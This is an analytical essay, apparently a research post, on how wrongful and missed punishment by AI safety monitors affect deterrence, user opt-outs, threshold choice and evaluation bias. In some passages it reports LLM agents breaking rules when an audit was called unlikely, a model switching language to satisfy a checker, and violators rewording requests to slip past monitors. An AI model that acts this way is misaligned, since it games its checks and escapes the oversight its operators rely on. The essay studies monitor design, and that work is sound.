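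Okamoto's models responded to information about enforcement, whereas Huynh's mostly ignored the risk. One explanation is that wording influences models more than probabilities do. Okamoto and colleagues told their agent to save money and described the audit as "unlikely". The agent may have taken this as permission to break the rule. If so, the wording of a monitor's message could affect an agent more than the monitor's error rate does.

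A message can also prompt an agent to reconsider. When a user asked Okamoto's agents to double-check a choice, those that had complied with the rule still did so 80 to 100 per cent of the time, and those that had broken it often corrected themselves. GLM was an exception, as it tended to become less compliant when it had complied and to persist when it had broken the rule. Questioning a compliant choice therefore did little harm with most of these models, though a neutral question is milder than a refusal.

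### How users respond

Unlike a fixed agent, people can learn from repeated blocks over several months, turn the monitor off or stop using the product. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a similar choice, in which applicants decide whether to cheat a selection system and risk a penalty if an audit catches them. Suppose acceptance is worth 10, cheating costs 4 and the penalty is 200. If an audit always detects cheating, auditing 3 per cent of applicants is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

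Suppose an audit wrongly penalizes 10 per cent of the honest applicants it checks. Raising the audit rate above 3 per cent deters no more cheating and penalizes more honest people. Once the rate passes 50 per cent, an honest applicant expects to lose more than acceptance is worth, so even qualified people do not apply.

In theory, replacing some audits with a larger penalty can keep the same deterrent and lead to fewer false accusations, but each one does more damage. If the harm grows faster than the penalty and nobody compensates the falsely accused, rare but severe punishment can be worse for honest users. An AI company faces a similar choice if it can suspend accounts as well as block single requests.

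#### Switching the monitor off

Wrongful punishment can lead to missed punishment when it makes users turn off the monitor. Suppose a classifier misses 17 per cent of violations, and a quarter of users, otherwise typical, disable it. Every violation in their sessions would go through, so the overall miss rate would rise to about 38 per cent. A stricter setting that catches more violations could therefore protect fewer people if it causes enough users to opt out.

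Users may also opt out too readily, because they suffer all the harm from wrongful blocks but only part of the harm from violations. In the earlier example with one violation in a thousand actions, the monitor was worth using if a violation did at least about five times as much harm as a wrongful block. If half of a violation's harm falls on other people, a self-interested user would keep the monitor only if a violation did at least about ten times as much harm as a wrongful block.

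A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission checks, so opting out is common, but this does not show that mistaken blocks are the reason.

#### Approving without reading

Users can also leave a check on but stop paying attention to it. Anthropic says that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission requests and worries that people who see many requests stop reading them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because careful users would also approve 93 per cent of requests if that share were harmless. To measure inattention, researchers would have to include some requests that users should reject and count how many they approve.

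Unnecessary requests for approval resemble wrongful punishment, because each one interrupts a user whose agent has done nothing wrong. If these requests lead people to approve everything, they also raise the rate of missed punishment. An automated classifier doesn't start approving everything after many requests, but auto mode passes control to a person after repeated refusals. If many of those refusals are mistaken, the person may get used to overruling the classifier.

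There is little direct evidence on complaints or on users who switch to another product. Complaints would probably understate the number of wrongful blocks, since many people won't bother to report a minor delay. They could also overstate it, because a user whose request broke a rule may still think the block was unfair. As with Facebook's deletions, only an independent review could show which blocks were mistaken.

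### The missing experiment

An experiment could test both errors in a repeated public goods game where a program fines language-model agents. It could use the Copenhagen rules with the higher fine of 0.8 per point kept. The researchers would set *a* and *b* independently at zero, 10 or 20 per cent. Three of the nine combinations would have a *J* of 0.8: 20 per cent wrongful punishment alone, 20 per cent missed punishment alone, and 10 per cent of each. If the simplest theory is right, contributions should be the same in all three.

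Wrongful fines take more money, though, so with the same contributions a player would earn on average 3.2 points less per round under wrongful punishment alone than under missed punishment alone. The researchers could match expected payoffs without changing the reward for contributing by adding 3.2 points to everyone's earnings under wrongful punishment alone and 1.6 in the mixed case. The lowest possible payoffs would still differ, so some groups should also start with different amounts of money, as in the Milan theft game.

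Some conditions should have no errors, and others a *J* of zero. If agents contribute the same amount under both, they aren't responding to enforcement, and equal results for wrongful and missed punishment would mean little. Some agents should know the error rates in advance, while others have to learn them from experience, as they would outside a laboratory. The researchers should also keep the wording of the penalty the same and prevent messages between agents, since wording and messages both strongly affected earlier games.

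A program could impose the fines. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) includes a fixed program that monitors a simulated market and increases penalties. Researchers could make such a program err at chosen rates.

#### Explanations and appeals

Some agents should receive only the fine, while others also receive a reason. Results from Seyedin and colleagues hint that giving a reason might matter. When the manager's punishments and reasons were public, GPT-4o, Claude and Grok never broke their promises about how much they would contribute. When players could see neither who had punished them nor why, these models broke between 2.0 and 4.3 per cent of them. Qwen broke about 21 per cent in both cases. But this comparison changed who could see the punishment as well as whether players saw a reason.

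Other agents should be able to appeal. Successful appeals against wrongful fines lower *a*, so any improvement in cooperation might come from fewer wrongful fines rather than from the chance to object. If appeals cancel half of all wrongful fines and no correct ones, the comparison group should have no appeals and half the wrongful-punishment rate. Violators will appeal too, and if some win by mistake, *b* will rise, so the comparison group would also need the same higher *b*.

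Researchers could separate prevention from deterrence by having the program block selfish choices in some groups instead of issuing fines. They would count attempted as well as completed violations, then remove the monitor for the last few rounds. If attempts stayed constant, the monitor had only prevented violations. If attempts fell while the monitor was active and rose after agents learned it was gone, it had deterred the agents.

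The experiment would need many more runs than the existing studies. Okamoto and colleagues estimate that 25 attempts leave an uncertainty range about 20 percentage points wide. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 400 attempts. Because agents in a group influence each other, each group should count as a single observation. The same study found overall compliance rates from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent across its models, so one model's results could not represent the others. A parallel version with human users should let them turn the monitor off, to test whether wrongful blocks lead them to do so.

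## When error rates depend on the policy being enforced

When a company changes its written rule, threshold or penalty, *a* and *b* usually change too, either directly or because people adapt.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a monitor scores every action and flags any that score above a threshold. Harmless actions score 0 on average and violations score 2, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so every threshold produces some errors of each kind. In the table, the fine is the smallest that deters a person who gains 10 by breaking the rule. The last column shows how much a person who follows the rule can expect to pay in wrongful fines at that level.

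| Threshold | *a* | *b* | *J* | Fine needed | Average wrongful fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 0.62 | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.68 | 14.6 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 0.62 | 16.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 0.48 | 21.0 | 0.5 |

*J* is highest at a threshold of 1, where the two curves cross. Above that point, each score is more common among violations than among harmless actions, so raising the threshold increases *b* by more than it reduces *a*. Going from 1.5 to 1.6, for example, lowers *a* by 1.2 percentage points and raises *b* by 3.6. Below the crossing point, raising the threshold reduces *a* by more than it increases *b*. Rizzolli and Saraceno prove the same result for courts without assuming bell curves.

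*J* is fairly flat near its peak. Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.1 lowers *a* from 15.9 to 13.6 per cent but reduces *J* by only about 0.002. An authority with another reason to avoid wrongful punishment, such as the cost of punishing, therefore loses very little deterrence by setting the threshold slightly above the crossing point.

Further from the peak, the authority needs a noticeably larger fine, which helps only if enforcers impose it and people respond to it. Judges in an earlier experiment convicted less often when fines rose. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, Baumann and Friehe (2015) found no such effect overall among 168 participants who decided, on uncertain evidence, whether to punish someone for taking another player's points. But the players who could take points responded to how likely they thought punishment was, and showed no measurable response to whether the fine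 was 10 or 20 points. If people under a monitor behave the same way, a company that raises its threshold from 1 to 2 can't restore deterrence by raising the fine from 14.6 to 21.

### Rewriting the rule

Changing the written rule can make both errors more common or both less common, whereas changing the threshold trades one for the other. Suppose a company broadens its rule to cover milder conduct, so that violations score 1 on average while harmless actions still score 0. The best threshold is then 0.5, where both error rates are 31 per cent, *J* is 0.38 and deterring a gain of 10 takes a fine of 26. If the company leaves the threshold at 1, the wrongful punishment rate *a* stays at 16 per cent, but the missed violation rate *b* rises to 50 per cent and the fine needed is 29.

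A more precise rule can reduce both errors at once. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) had 23 models estimate the probability that a coding agent's action broke each rule, using two versions of the same rules. One version defined each rule in a single sentence, and the other added examples of what the rule did and didn't cover. The probability threshold was 0.5 throughout. The table shows results for four of the models.

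| Model | *a*, definition only | *a*, with examples | *b*, definition only | *b*, with examples | *J*, definition only | *J*, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 1.8% | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 2.7% | 1.2% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Clef Flash | 0.5% | 0.7% | 46.0% | 19.9% | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Classify-1 | 5.5% | 2.5% | 38.2% | 30.1% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

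The examples lowered *b* for all 23 models and *a* for 21 of them. Three strong models did about as well when given the same information in ordinary paragraphs, so their improvement apparently came from the clearer boundaries rather than the format.

Beno works for a company whose product includes this kind of monitor, and the test used artificial actions that language models had labelled. The labels followed the fuller version of each rule, so some of the "misses" under the short definitions may be reasonable readings of a vague sentence. Error rates can also change when the rule and threshold stay the same. For two of the models, the share of violations caught differed by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points between identical requests made two weeks apart.

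Adding a rule also usually raises *a* for each action, even if the existing rules work as well as before, because each action is then checked against one more rule that could be wrongly applied. With short definitions, Jev wrongly applied a rule only 2.5 per cent of the time, but it checked each action against 23 rules and would have interrupted 30.6 per cent of harmless actions. With examples, it would have interrupted 4.8 per cent.

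Vague rules can lead a monitor to flag too much or too little. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models varying amounts of detail about the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. With only short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags. But in *PolicyGuard* (2026), a monitor for coding agents flagged fewer harmless prompts with a one-line policy than with the full text (1.6 per cent compared with 3.0). It also caught far fewer violations, so its accuracy fell from 96.8 to 64.6 per cent.

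#### Some rules are harder to enforce

Some monitors read the written rule each time they judge a case, so a company can change the rule without training a new classifier. But a monitor's error rates under one rule do not reliably predict its error rates under another.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two monitors of this kind. On two public tests, they had F1 scores between 79 and 83 per cent. F1 combines the share of violations that a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct. In a harder test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right for every policy. The larger model scored 46.3 per cent and the smaller one 43.6 per cent.

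Models can score this low even if they judge each policy fairly well. If its errors were independent, a monitor that was right 92.6 per cent of the time on each of ten policies would be right on all ten only 46 per cent of the time. OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than these models. A company may therefore have to choose between a monitor that is easy to switch to a new policy and one that makes fewer mistakes.

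*BELLS-O* (2026) tested the smaller model on several categories of harmful content. The model detected about 71 to 99 per cent of harmful examples, depending on the category, so *b* ranged from about 1 to 29 per cent for the same monitor.

Error rates can vary even more when companies write their own rules. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor on 543 conversations under rules such as a gym's ban on revealing members' appointment times. The monitor was wrong in 73.4 per cent of cases when the rule required factual knowledge, 60.7 per cent when it had several clauses and 53.4 per cent when it required counting. It was wrong in only 1.4 per cent of cases under industry-specific rules.

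If half the conversations in a category broke the rule, an error rate above 50 per cent would put *J* below zero, so following the rule would be more likely to lead to a flag than breaking it. But the split may not have been even in each category, and the test averaged only 34 conversations in each of its 16 categories.

Older monitors, which learned a fixed list of harms, did much worse on custom rules. Meta's LlamaGuard3 had an average F1 score of 72.1 per cent on standard safety tests but 13.1 per cent on the custom rules. The largest version of DynaGuard scored 81.1 and 73.1 per cent, respectively.

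A monitor may also go on enforcing an old rule after the company has changed it. In a dataset of 50,000 posts from *Case as Judge* (2026), a policy change altered the correct label for 10,000, so a classifier that applied the old policy perfectly would be wrong about a fifth of them. Giving a monitor the new rule doesn't always fix this. According to *SingGuard* (2026), monitors often learn to associate certain content with a fixed label and may keep applying that label whatever the current rule is.

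A test with only one rule can't detect this habit. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests monitors on each image under both a permissive rule and a strict one. A monitor gets credit only if it allows the image under the permissive rule and blocks it under the strict one.

### When people adapt to the monitor

Violators who know how a monitor works can change their actions just enough to avoid a flag. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) models this as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant then changes some features of his case if a better verdict is worth the effort. The Jury's best choice, called the strategic optimum, is the classifier that is most accurate after the Contestant responds.

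In the original example, where violations score 2 on average, suppose violators can easily lower their scores by up to 1 point, perhaps by rewording a request. If the threshold stays at 1, violators who would have scored between 1 and 2 now fall below it, and *b* rises from 16 to 50 per cent. The best threshold against these violators is 0.5, where *J* is 0.38, so disguise does as much damage here as the broader rule did.

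Now suppose compliers can lower their scores in the same way. The Jury can then set the threshold at 0, because only people who would originally have scored above 1 will still be above it. Both error rates return to 16 per cent. But about a third of compliers now have to reword harmless requests to avoid a flag, and the error rates don't measure this extra work.

Real monitors use many features, which makes the strategic optimum much harder to find. Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating it is NP-hard in general, including when the Jury already knows the correct verdict for everyone. This means no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that finding a local optimum, which is a classifier that no small change would improve, is also intractable under a standard assumption.

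A larger fine also gives violators more reason to disguise their violations. If disguise costs 12 and prevents an otherwise certain flag, it is worthwhile when the fine is 15 but not when it is 10. A company that raises the fine to make up for missed violations may therefore cause more violations to be missed.

#### Retraining on new cases

A company whose monitor gets worse can retrain it on recent cases, but the new monitor may change people's behaviour again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this feedback in *Performative Prediction*, where they call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict.

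A monitor is performatively stable if no other monitor would do better on the cases that arise while it is in use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) contrasts this with performative optimality, which requires judging each monitor on the cases that would arise if that monitor were in use.

A stable monitor may not be the best one. Suppose violators disguise their actions more when the threshold is lower, so that they score 1 + *t*/2 on average at threshold *t*, while harmless actions still score 0 on average. For any fixed set of cases, the best threshold is half the violators' average score.

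If the company starts with a threshold of 1, violators score 1.5 on average and *J* is 0.53. On those cases, a threshold of 0.75 would raise *J* to 0.55. But once the company adopts it, violators lower their average score to 1.375 and *J* falls to 0.51. With further retraining, the threshold settles at 0.67, where *J* is 0.50. Each round of retraining looks like an improvement on the latest cases, but the company would have done better to raise the threshold to about 1.24, the performatively optimal value, where *J* is 0.54.

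Perdomo and colleagues show when retraining will settle at a stable point that is also nearly optimal. Their theory, performative prediction, includes strategic classification as a special case. However, according to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), performative prediction assumes that cases change smoothly in response to the monitor, while strategic classification starts from people's goals.

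Behaviour doesn't change smoothly when violators move just below whatever threshold the company sets. A slightly lower threshold would then catch them all in the latest cases, so no single threshold is stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that a broad class of learning methods still reaches a stable outcome if the company can choose at random among several monitors. Their result holds however people respond, but the stable outcome may not be the best one.

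A model in training can adapt to a checker more completely than most people would. For example, Egashira and colleagues' model switched to Chinese to satisfy one that rejected English.

#### Discouraging harmless activity

People who comply may give up harmless activities that could get them flagged. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, shows in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* that maximizing *J* is best if deterrence is the only goal. But in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2011), he argues that an authority also has to account for the loss of useful activities.

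The first table in this section shows why this can favour a higher threshold. Suppose a harmless activity is worth 2 to someone, who can avoid any risk of a flag by giving it up. With a threshold of 1 and a fine of 14.6, the person would pay an average of 2.3 in wrongful fines by continuing, so they give up the activity. If the threshold is 1.5 and the fine is 16, that average falls to 1.1 and they continue. Both combinations deter anyone who would gain less than 10 by breaking the rule instead of complying. A company that can raise its fine may therefore do better with a threshold above the one that maximizes *J*.

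Kaplow finds that the best standard also depends on whether authorities watch for violations, investigate known harmful acts or audit people at random.

### When compliance improves

When enforcement makes violations rarer, a larger share of flags is false, even if *a* and *b* stay the same. In the original example with a threshold of 1, that share rises from 43 per cent when 20 per cent of actions break the rule to 90 per cent when only 2 per cent do. If managers conclude from this that the monitor has deteriorated and raise the threshold to 2, *J* falls from 0.68 to 0.48.

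Some standards of proof produce this reaction automatically. Suppose a monitor flags an action only if it is more likely than not to be a violation. When 20 per cent of actions are violations, the threshold is about 1.7 and *J* is 0.58. When 2 per cent are violations, the threshold is about 2.9, the monitor misses 83 per cent of them, and *J* falls to 0.17. The fine needed to deter a gain of 10 rises from about 17 to 59. As compliance improves, the monitor becomes more lenient, and complying may no longer be worthwhile.

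A classifier that flags actions with an estimated probability of violation above 50 per cent works like the more-likely-than-not rule if its estimates account for the base rate. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that the best standard depends on almost entirely different factors from those behind that rule.

The base rate also depends on the written rule. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applies five policies to the same set of images, and the share that counts as unsafe ranges from zero under the most permissive policy to 59 per cent under the strictest. A company can therefore change the base rate by rewriting its rule, even if no one changes their behaviour.

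A monitor's overall accuracy can be misleading if the mix of cases in a test differs from the mix in ordinary use. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports 85.2 per cent accuracy on tests of content safety, although the monitor wrongly flagged 54.3 per cent of the safe examples, so safe examples must have made up at most about 27 per cent of the test. If 98 per cent of cases were safe, the same monitor would be right less than half the time.

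#### Measuring errors on flagged cases

A company that reviews only flagged actions can learn how many flags are wrong, but it can't estimate *b*, because the violations the monitor missed never reach the reviewers.

Bluesky's moderation system illustrates the problem. Among the posts it had labelled as harmful, the system had by definition caught every violation. But when Majumdar and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 1,000 posts, they judged 2.7 per cent unsafe, and the system had caught only 12 per cent of those. The 12 per cent figure is imprecise because it is based on just 27 unsafe posts, but it is clearly far below 100 per cent.

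The sample also affects *a*. The table shows error rates for Google's Gemini 3.5 on three samples of 1,000 Bluesky posts, calculated from the share of its flags that were correct and the share of unsafe posts it caught.

| Sample of posts | Share judged unsafe | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | about 2% | 33% |
| Unlabelled, but similar to labelled posts | 34.6% | about 12% | 13% |
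| Already labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | about 68% | 3% |

Bluesky's system had already mistaken the harmless posts in the last sample for violations, so they are unusually hard to judge. A company that tested Gemini only on those labelled posts would conclude that the model catches nearly every violation but flags two-thirds of harmless posts. On random posts, it misses a third of violations and flags very few harmless posts.

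To avoid this bias, a company has to review a random sample that includes unflagged actions. This takes a lot of work when violations are rare. In the example with a threshold of 1 and a violation rate of 2 per cent, only about four in every 1,000 unflagged actions break the rule, so reviewers would have to check thousands of them to estimate *b* with any precision.

### What remains of the equality

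Raising *a* by one percentage point still reduces *J* by as much as raising *b* by one percentage point. Png's result therefore holds for small changes that affect only one error rate and nothing else. Some measures come close to this, such as an appeals process that overturns only wrongful flags.

A change in enforcement policy seldom alters one error rate and nothing else. Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.5 lowers *a* by 9 percentage points but raises *b* by 15. Rewriting the rule can change both rates and which actions count as violations. A larger fine can lead violators to disguise their actions and people who comply to give up harmless ones. Before using the equality to predict how such a change will affect cooperation, a company would have to measure both error rates again under the new policy, after people have had time to adapt.
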